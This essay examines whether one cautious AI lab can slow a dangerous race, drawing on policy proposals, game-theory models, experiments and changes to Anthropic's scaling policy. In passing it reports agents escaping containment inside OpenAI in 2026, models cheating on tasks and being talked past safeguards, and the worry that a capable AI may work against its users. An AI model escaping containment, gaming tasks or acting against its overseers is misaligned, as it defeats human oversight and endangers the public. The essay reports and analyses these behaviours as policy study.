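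In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) says he doesn't know whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that one could do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has a greater one, to do everything possible to "change the circumstances". Amodei can point to his campaigns for regulation and pacing, but Soares thinks Anthropic has not acted sensibly given its own leaders' view of the danger.

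### Telling the theory from an excuse

A company that only wanted to win would also say that the world needs it in front. Most of the time, it would act the same way as a company that sincerely believed this, so the useful evidence comes from cases where the two would act differently.

In his reply to Calvin, Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer, including the delay of its Mythos-class models. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions. Even a wholly voluntary sacrifice is evidence of a company's sincerity, not its influence, because a company can give up a lot of money without changing what anyone else does.

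Evidence of influence has to show that rivals changed because of Anthropic. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, warns that similar safety frameworks at several labs prove little, since the same regulatory pressure could have produced them all. Stronger evidence would be rivals adopting a burdensome practice before any law was in prospect, and soon after losing recruits because they lacked it. If rivals' hiring records became public, researchers could test Amodei's story directly. It would also help to know whether rivals were slower to adopt equally useful practices that Anthropic had never advertised.

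In a true race to the top, Anthropic should sometimes follow a competitor's lead. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how well they predict text, with no assurance that competitors would do the same. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch" and a possible basis for pacing, but acknowledges that OpenAI may expect such a measure to favor it. If Anthropic matched the disclosure, or backed a pacing rule that left it worse off than OpenAI, commercial self-interest would not explain the decision well. Zarkesh fears that Anthropic will find reasonable objections to any such rule and be unable to tell them apart from its competitive interests.

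Anthropic could also commit itself in advance. Amodei says the company would stop if it ever came to believe that AI can't be built safely, but a company can put off reaching an unwelcome belief for a long time. Anthropic could instead say which practices it expects rivals to adopt, by what date, and what it will give up if they haven't.

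## The view that only joint restraint or a halt is enough

Some people accept that a careful company can improve its rivals' behaviour but still think this won't make the world safe. Nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, meaning how to make it reliably do what people intend, and these people expect the research to take many years. A company can wait only until its rivals catch up. If alignment takes ten years and the company's lead is eight months, waiting that long would still leave researchers more than nine years short. If the whole country's lead is eight months, they would be just as far short even if every company in the country waited.

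### A slowdown of many years

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It recommends, rather than predicts, a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies in several countries keep developing AI, but slowly and under a deal that both governments can verify. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group's members are "not exactly de-growthers" and want the benefits of AI without the risks.

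Amodei thinks the right choices can make those risks very small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026), who works with Kokotajlo, reads this as a hope that an American slowdown would be enough. He argues that making the risks very small requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international deal is probably necessary. Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He also likes waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to make later ones more capable, but he estimates that 60 to 90 days of waiting would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

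Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. In Lifland's view, development should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese Communist Party seems determined to race to superintelligence regardless. Even then, American companies should go as slowly as they can without losing to China, while the government looks for ways to slow China down.

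In this plan, America pauses before there is any deal. Lifland wants the pause partly to show China that America is serious, and an offer is more believable from a government that has already given something up. But the pause also uses up the American lead. Suppose America is eight months ahead, Chinese labs keep working at full speed and the talks collapse after five months. American labs then resume with a lead of about three months. That could give Chinese negotiators a reason to prolong the talks.

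How much this matters depends on how long alignment takes. Losing five months of lead matters little if alignment takes a decade, because eight months would never have been enough, but it is a terrible risk if a few months of careful work could decide the outcome.

### An agreement to stop

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, wants a halt. Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues on its governance team drafted a treaty for one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Lifland names the treaty as an acceptable alternative to Plan A.

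Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be intolerable, since governments impose strict rules on far smaller dangers, such as those of nuclear power. They think the danger is real because developers don't write an AI's goals into it. Automated training adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them why a model did something or how it will act in a new situation. Companies still can't reliably stop today's models from cheating on tasks or from helping users who phrase a forbidden request cleverly. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only once AI is so capable that people could not recover from a mistake. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff whose edge nobody can see.

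The events of 2026 fit this account fairly well. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) trace the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident back to May, when agents began escaping containment inside OpenAI. A company that can't contain these systems seems unlikely to contain much stronger ones. But people noticed and survived these failures and could learn from them, which is how engineers make most technologies safer. The case for a halt depends on the further claim that learning from failures stops working at some point, which no incident that people survive can prove.

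The draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations), about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller ones would need no permission. People could still use existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars or medical diagnosis.

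Governments would also have to know where the chips are. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. So someone with a small unregistered cluster could run experiments, but a prohibited training run would be very slow.

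A ban on some research is probably the hardest term to accept. It would cover work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and the authors say they are "not excited" about it. They include it because better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years (10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵), which is below the level at which inspectors would look at it. Without the ban, governments would have to keep lowering the limits until they were policing ordinary computers.

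The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each has a veto, and other countries could join it later. A country that worked towards superintelligence anyway would first face sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb its data centres, whether or not it had signed. A member could leave after twelve months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. The restrictions would last, possibly for decades, until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years and broadly agreed on methods that work.

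Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement would give up useful technology and America's lead, and would hurt financial markets. They also accept that governments could abuse powers to track chips and researchers, but think the present course is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They point to nuclear treaties as evidence that rivals can inspect each other. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. The world has survived these failures, but Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built outside their agreement could be fatal. They would therefore authorise military force, so the agreement itself could start a war.

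In late 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for such an agreement did not exist. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with declarations and shared information. But waiting makes the agreement harder to design. Their draft controls the training of new models much more tightly than the use of old ones because they assume existing models can't do much to advance AI research. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without human involvement. If a halt begins after that, inspectors will also have to monitor how people use existing models.

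One advantage of Plan A's slow advance over a halt is that if the deal breaks down after a few years, researchers will already have studied stronger AI and had its help. But regulators would have to keep judging which new models were safe, while companies accumulated chips and unused algorithms that anyone who broke the deal could suddenly exploit. A halt would depend less on regulators' judgement, but everyone else would have to be more patient.

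### Refusing to build frontier models

Some people also conclude that anyone worried about superintelligence should refuse to help build it. The blogger Scott Alexander, who opposes this view, describes it in *Against SURA* (2026) as requiring safety-minded companies to stop even if the race will continue without them, and their worried employees to quit.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith stated the case more carefully while explaining why he was joining Anthropic despite it. He moved there in November 2025 to work on the document that describes the character and values Claude should have. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) sets out the objection that frontier companies intensify the race, bring dangerous AI closer and may eventually release something that destroys humanity, and that a new employee should expect, roughly, to strengthen whatever the company is already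 doing.

This objection applies at least partly to safety work. A researcher who makes Claude more dependable also improves Anthropic's product, and the revenue helps pay for the next model. The objection doesn't assume that quitting would end the race. Most people think it is wrong to help with something terrible merely because somebody else would do it otherwise.

Carlsmith agrees with much of this. He gives the technology at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, says that no developer has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He thinks the only viable justification for building superintelligence is that others will build it anyway. He still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, largely because a frontier company is well placed to publish safety research and support regulation, as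 Amodei also argues. He feels worse when he imagines the field without Anthropic, though he notes that one must also imagine what its staff would do instead. He also thinks an individual can do good work even inside a company that does harm overall.

Carlsmith also considers whether Anthropic should stop because it would want every company to stop. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and a company that reasons this way hopes its rivals will do the same and stop too. He replies that some competitors say they will continue regardless, so Anthropic's decision to stop would not lead them to stop.

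This is a good reply to the claim that nobody who cares about safety should work at a lab, since one sufficiently valuable job refutes it. It is a weaker defense of the company. Carlsmith is wary of any story in which Anthropic does good while severely damaging its business, yet he says it may one day have to drop out of the race alone. He also planned to accept Anthropic shares for the time being and acknowledged that they could bias him.

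### If alignment takes only a year or two

The arguments for a long slowdown and for a halt, and much of the argument for abstaining, depend on alignment taking far longer than any lead would last. The table shows how much time different groups could gain by stopping. The estimates for countries come from Scher and colleagues.

| Who stops | Time until the next developer catches up |
|---|---|
| The leading American lab | Its lead over the next lab, perhaps weeks or months |
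| All American labs | About six months |
| All American and Chinese labs | Perhaps two years |
| Everyone | As long as the agreement holds |

If alignment takes a year or two, the world doesn't need a decades-long halt, but one company still can't gain enough time by itself. Nor can the United States unless it lengthens its lead, which Amodei hopes to do by denying China advanced chips. A deal between the United States and China might provide just enough time, even if other countries stayed out. If alignment takes only a few months, restraint by the leading company could be enough.

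Alexander prefers a global pause, but if nobody can arrange one, he wants the safety-minded companies to pause together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest reckless rival lasts. They would "burn the lead" on alignment research, then release their superintelligence just before the rival could release its own. They would wait until the last moment to pause because by then they would have very advanced AI to help them. If that AI made research ten times faster, they could do five years of research at the old pace in six months.

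Scher and colleagues doubt this plan would work. An AI too weak to be dangerous may also be too weak to solve alignment quickly, and one strong enough to solve it may already be working against the people who rely on it. Lifland also rejects the idea that high confidence is only a year or two away, even with help from AI, and Alexander himself calls the plan dangerous.

People also disagree about how much safety is enough. A year of work might halve the risk without making it small. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially, but they don't want governments to fix the length at five years in advance, because nobody knows whether that would be enough. Someone who is sure the race will continue either way should welcome a smaller improvement.

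### What a company could still do

On these views, a company's own safeguards matter less than its power to bring others to an agreement. Labs can call for an agreement, as frontier-lab employees did by signing the July appeal. Fortune (2026) reported that the labs wanted government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once. Labs can also help prepare for a treaty. Scher and colleagues recommend that labs privately share information about their most advanced systems with officials, and that governments and industry develop chips that can report their location and activity.

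A company could also stop first. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues that Alexander has attacked a weak version of this idea. In Irving's version, a lab announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. It defines the pause in whatever way suits its own teams, then works with other companies and countries on a common definition. Its researchers move to alignment and product work instead of losing their jobs. If no one else pauses, the lab resumes training.

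Companies could instead promise to stop only if others do. Irving thinks this isn't necessarily easier to arrange, even if it sounds safer, because each company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing. His own plan still has some of this difficulty, since the lab that stopped would later have to judge whether enough others had followed.

The disagreement between Irving and Alexander depends largely on how likely others would be to follow. Suppose a lab gives up two months of its lead to try a pause, and success would bring a joint slowdown of ten years. If every month of delay is equally valuable, the attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 2 ÷ 120, or about 1.7%. But if Alexander is right that the last months before superintelligence are the best time for alignment research, the two lost months might be worth ten times as much as ordinary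 ones, and the chance would have to be above about 17%. Alexander fears that people would give up the fallback plan for an "infinitesimal" improvement in the odds of a global pause. Irving's promise to resume is meant to limit how much of that plan a company could lose.

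## Models and experiments on racing and safety

Economists and game theorists use equations to study how rivals would respond to one company's restraint, which requires them to state each assumption about the rivals explicitly. The companies in these models are imaginary, so the models can't give the odds that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in holding back. But they can help identify the conditions under which one company's caution would help, be wasted or backfire.

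### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

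A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team dislikes that outcome. At e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster, and at e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, as long as the win is safe.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then wins, and its expected value is about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader wins and the runner-up can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worthwhile when

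s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore afford safety of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. This gives s = min(1, Δ/e), the same result that Armstrong and colleagues state with only a brief explanation. For a lead of 0.2:

| Enmity e | Leader's safety s | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

Halving the enmity does as much good as doubling the lead.

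The rules of Armstrong and colleagues' model also determine what happens if the leader chooses complete safety anyway, a case they don't consider. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the runner-up can now win with safety just under 0.8 and has no reason to go lower, so the chance of disaster falls from 80% to about 20%. But if a third team is only 0.05 behind the runner-up, the runner-up has to reduce its safety to 0.05 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster rises to 95%. Whether the leader's choice reduces the risk therefore depends on how closely matched the next two teams are.

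The model also has results on the number of teams and on what they know. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and a larger µ means that skill matters more than risk-taking. With µ = 2 and e = 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
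| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, adding more teams usually makes the race closer and reduces safety. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others. Knowing rivals' capabilities is dangerous because a team that finds a rival close behind has a strong reason to cut corners.

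Companies might be able to reduce enmity by all promising to donate part of any enormous profits from AI, which would make losing less painful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the model. Suppose e = 1, the lead is 0.2, every firm pledges half the prize, and everyone values the donated half at 60% of what the winner would get from keeping it. Enmity then falls to an effective 0.625 and the chance of disaster to 68%. The paper proposes that the pledge take effect only once all competitors have signed. By the same reasoning, though, a leader that pledged alone would lower the chance of disaster to about 71%, because the runner-up would have less to fear from the leader's victory. The leader would also be slightly better off, since it would value the extra safety more than the money it gave away.

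### A race of many rounds

Teams in that model choose once, but *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) lets developers choose again in every round. A SAFE round costs money and moves a developer forward one step, while an UNSAFE round costs nothing extra and moves it v steps, where v is greater than 1. The first to finish wins a large prize, but a developer that is always UNSAFE loses everything with probability p. The 100 developers in the population race in pairs and tend to imitate whoever earns more.

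In a short race, the prize matters far more than income along the way. Two UNSAFE developers share the prize, as two SAFE ones do, but they get it v times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. As a pair, they do better being SAFE when v(1 − p) < 1, that is, when p > 1 − 1/v.

Developers that imitate higher earners can end up UNSAFE even when all of them would earn more by being SAFE. On a scale where a SAFE developer earns 1 against another SAFE developer, it earns 0 against an UNSAFE one, because the UNSAFE rival finishes first. An UNSAFE developer earns 2v(1 − p) against a SAFE rival, since it takes the whole prize, and v(1 − p) against an UNSAFE one. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind, SAFE earns more only when 3v(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/(3v). For v = 1.5, that requires p above 78%, although developers would earn more if all were SAFE than if all were UNSAFE once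 p exceeds 33%.

| Chance of losing everything | Better for the developers as a group | What spreads by imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | UNSAFE | UNSAFE |
| 33% to 78% | SAFE | UNSAFE |
| Above 78% | SAFE | SAFE |

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps when the probability of a setback, p, is in the middle range, does nothing when p is higher, and may do harm when p is lower. However, they measure welfare by the developers' average earnings. If a setback also hurt millions of bystanders, safety would be better for society at a much lower p, and regulation would do harm in far fewer cases.

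The model also includes a developer that starts SAFE and then copies its rival's last move, as a careful lab might do to encourage good behaviour by example. In a short race this doesn't help, because an UNSAFE rival gets ahead in the first round and stays ahead. In a long race, where income along the way matters more than the prize, SAFE and copying developers can displace the UNSAFE ones. Labs that expect AI to start improving itself within a year or two probably think they are in a short race.

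Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, reran the race on networks where a few developers have many more connections than the rest. UNSAFE behaviour became rarer in almost every setting, and the researchers suggest that intervening with a well-connected minority could influence everyone. This is the modelling result closest to Amodei's hopes for a leading company. But the benefit disappeared when every developer in the simulation competed with every other, as frontier labs do. The simulated populations also had at least 100 members, while the frontier has only a handful of labs.

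### How much one lab's restraint achieves

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models three labs racing from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes the main numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

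Gan works out how much safer one more month of delay would have to make the world before a lab would accept it. The unit is cumulative hazard H, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A 75% probability is a hazard of about 1.39. A racing lab accepts another month only if the delay lowers H by at least 0.083, or 8.3% a month in Gan's terms. That figure has three parts:

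| Reason to hurry | Share of the 8.3% |
|---|---|
| Discounting: a payoff is worth less if it comes later | 0.25 |
| Shared hazard: a lab counts only a third of the danger its speed adds | 0.50 |
| Contest: arriving earlier improves its odds of winning the market | 7.5 |

If one rule slowed all three labs equally, none would gain on the others, and the labs would jointly accept another month to reduce the chance of catastrophe by just 0.25%. They would then take 69 months, and that chance would be 6%.

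The contest's figure of 7.5 is partly a result of the model's assumptions. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that split. The contest's share of the total danger also depends on whether the contest or the shared hazard is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between 75% and 6%, but removing it second closes only 39%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the two figures are 69% and 20%.

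Gan then models one lab slowing down alone. The lab cuts capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, nearly a halt. Its rivals cut their share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. The lab achieves 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs. If the rivals had not reacted, two-thirds of the original hazard would have remained, and the chance of catastrophe would have been about 61%. So about 14 of the 18 percentage points come from the lab creating less danger itself, and only about 4 from its influence on rivals. That influence also depends on the size of the prize. With a smaller prize, a slight slowdown by one lab would make its rivals speed up.

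Cutting the chance of catastrophe by 18 points, from 75% to 57%, would be an enormous achievement for one company. But the company would give up almost all chance of winning the race, and a 57% chance of catastrophe is still hard to call safe.

Labs' reactions also offset some of the benefit of extra safety work. If every lab raises its share of computing power for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%, because labs respond by putting 75% of their computing power into capability research.

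In Gan's model, the risk rises with the number of labs, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four. According to Gan, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) also find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. The labs in Gan's model are identical, though, so its risk figures don't show what would happen if an unusually careful lab joined.

A lab could do far more if it had no rivals. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a single lab whose regulator limits the monthly danger and allows at most 12 months of delay. Without new safety knowledge, the most advanced model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If all computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction about 17 months. The lab has 30 months, counting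 the original 18 and the delay, so it can't meet the limit in time if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

In one workable plan, the lab spends the first year entirely on safety and then develops at the original pace. Computing power quadruples in that year, so capability research that once needed half of the lab's computing power now needs only an eighth, and the rest goes to safety. Even if safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as assumed, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. But customers would get nothing for 30 months, which would ruin any company whose rivals were still selling. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a less demanding version of the plan needs only 7.5 months of learning, but nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

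How much a pause by the leader helps also depends on whether the danger ends when the leader succeeds. Another of Gan's papers, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), models a leading country and a follower that keeps racing. If the leader's success ends the danger, a 12-month pause spent on safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. If the follower later builds its own dangerous AI, the pause cuts that chance only from 99% to 94%. The case for acting alone therefore depends heavily on Amodei's expectation that carefully built AI will defend against carelessly built AI.

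### Rivals that watch each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that continually adjust how fast they advance, at speeds between 0 and 1. Safety knowledge grows on its own at speed g. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any moment, but only when the more capable firm has advanced beyond what safety knowledge allows.

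The simplest version has a constant disaster rate λ beyond the safe limit. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. If both firms keep pace with safety, each is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), where r is the discount rate and g is the speed of safety relative to racing. If both race forever, each is worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)). Pacing is therefore worth more when λ > (1 − g)(α − β). If its rival will race regardless, a firm that slows to the speed of safety gives up growth of (1 − g)α, so it gains from slowing for a while only when λ > (1 − g)α.

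With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms can't sustain pacing, and above 1, endless racing is no longer stable. Between the two thresholds, either pacing or racing can last, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.

In one example from this middle range, the leader slows until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, both are safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 if it had raced from the outset. The difference is only about 1.5%, but a company that cares only about profit still won't slow down first if it is certain the rival will race.

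Labs also use models internally before releasing them, so a rival can break a commitment to pacing for months before anyone notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing fails at low risk and can survive at high risk, regardless of how long this lag is. At intermediate risk, it survives only if the lag is short enough. A company that promptly reports its internal capabilities, and persuades its rival to do the same, could therefore make restraint easier for both.

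Fudenberg and Koh's result seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, but the two models make different assumptions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and can't respond to what they later see. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can punish a rival that speeds up, so knowing about it helps to deter it. Real labs are in both situations. News that a competitor is close behind may frighten a lab into hurrying, but it may also be the only way to check whether the competitor is keeping a promise.

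Stopping for good is harder than pausing. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), assumes that a firm that stops can't restart. If each firm learns of the other's decision only after a long delay, both may race until disaster strikes. Faster news usually helps, but it also gives each firm a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Firms also race to disaster if each thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, even though both would rather stop together. Irving's proposal avoids part of this problem, since a lab that pauses and promises to resume has not given up the race for good.

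### People playing the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how real people play a version of the SAFE/UNSAFE race. The analysis covers 338 people, recruited online, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a safe choice moved a player one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which they had played unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

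Two players who were always safe could expect about 59 units each. Two who were always unsafe could expect about 61 units if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

The researchers had predicted that people would play safer at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They had also predicted that people's general appetite for risk would matter, but it didn't. They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people followed their rival. Among players who were level and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe.

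Position in the race mattered less than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safely, each additional step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of unsafe play. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves (p = 0.113). The pattern slightly reversed for players who had just played unsafely against a safe rival. Position still predicted unsafe play better than the level of risk, which had no significant effect after the first round.

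If people respond to a rival's caution by being cautious themselves, one company's example could matter a good deal. But the researchers found this pattern after their predictions had failed, and they warn against treating it as cause and effect. The players also saw each other's choices after every round, whereas labs can hide theirs. Players who acted unsafely risked only their own winnings, so the experiment didn't test how people behave when they endanger everyone. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment also couldn't measure how much competition itself added to the risk-taking.

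### Language models playing the race

A month later Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models. The team, which included both researchers from the human experiment, compared 60 playing records from each of seven models with 340 from the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

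The best predictor of choices also differed between models. It was the rival's last move for Claude Sonnet 5, as it was for people, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two Gemini models. In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. After the researchers described its executive as a bold gambler, it did so 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last.

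Some of the seven models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. They didn't run this test on the seven models, so we don't know how well those tracked the race. The study is a good reason not to use language models as stand-ins for company executives. It is also a mild reason for caution at any lab that lets AI agents make competitive decisions, since the choice of model and a sentence of description can change how much risk the agents take.

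### What the models leave out

In nearly all this work, caution slows a lab down or uses money or computing power. But some safety work also improves the product. To include this in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, suppose the first half of the safety scale doesn't slow a lab down, because customers want it anyway. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can add 0.2 of safety that does slow it down, for a total of 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 30%. A lab that discovered and published a method for making products safer in this way could bring about that reduction without slowing down.

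Published research could also speed up safety progress for everyone, though Fudenberg and Koh treat its speed, g, as fixed. In the example with thresholds of 0.5 and 1, raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both thresholds, to 0.25 and 0.5, which lets two firms facing a disaster rate of 0.4 sustain pacing when they could not before. *Agreements Have a Clock* suggests that the follower's own safety work could also help. Where the follower's AI remains dangerous after the leader finishes, a rule that reserves the leader's computing power for safety and customers leaves a 90% chance of catastrophe. That chance falls to 51% if the follower does as much safety work of its own as the leader.

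The models partly include imitation and reputation. Developers in Han and colleagues' model copy whichever strategy is more successful, so reckless behavior spreads as readily as careful behavior. Reckless developers can be caught, but they lose only one round's income, which matters little when the prize is huge. No model here includes the recruits, journalists and customers who, in Amodei's account, reward careful practice. If those pressures are strong, the models understate what one lab can do. Establishing how far rivals have actually copied one another requires historical evidence.

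In these models, law is a rule imposed from outside, and no company lobbies for one. This may be the most important omission. By Gan's numbers, a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, while one lab nearly halting lowers it by 18. A lab that raised the chance of such a rule by about 26 percentage points would therefore reduce the expected danger as much as if it nearly halted, and it could stay in business while it tried.

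## Whether voluntary commitments survive pressure

In models of the race, two labs that would both prefer to go slower can do so only if each expects the other to keep its word. Labs have been making written commitments since 2023. Under pressure, a company can break a commitment or rewrite it before it has to be met. Rewriting it is more honest but may leave the public no safer. A company can also keep its commitment and bear the consequences, as Anthropic did in a dispute with the US defence department that reached the courts in 2026.

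### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consisted mainly of conditional promises. If a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place, known as an AI Safety Level (ASL). Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company also promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't get the right safeguards ready before its models reached the next level.

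In 2023, a footnote let Anthropic set aside its promise only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was moving so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer, even an ordinary competitor, was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then invest in persuading the US government to act. The promise had therefore already depended on rivals' behaviour for sixteen months when the company dropped it. Many people still thought it was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

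The policy changed what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company activated its third safety level, ASL-3, which included classifiers (programs that screen questions and answers for material on chemical and biological weapons). Looking back on the policy after two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) says it pushed the company to build these classifiers. Anthropic adds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own.

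Anthropic also loosened its rules in several smaller rewrites. Anthropic (2026) admits in a public log of changes that it once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In the version published with this admission, it extended the deadline to six months. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to design the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to exclude model theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could manage such a theft and that the weapons danger came mostly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. Each change has a sensible explanation, but a company that writes its own rules can find one whenever a rule becomes inconvenient.

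### What replaced it in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready for the next level of danger | Anthropic pauses, unless the footnote applies | No general promise to pause |
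| Existing protections against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Anthropic keeps or improves them whatever rivals do |
| Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves | Required at higher levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic makes a full case that it has reduced the risks | Threshold removed |
| Public account of risk | Reports on particular models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months |

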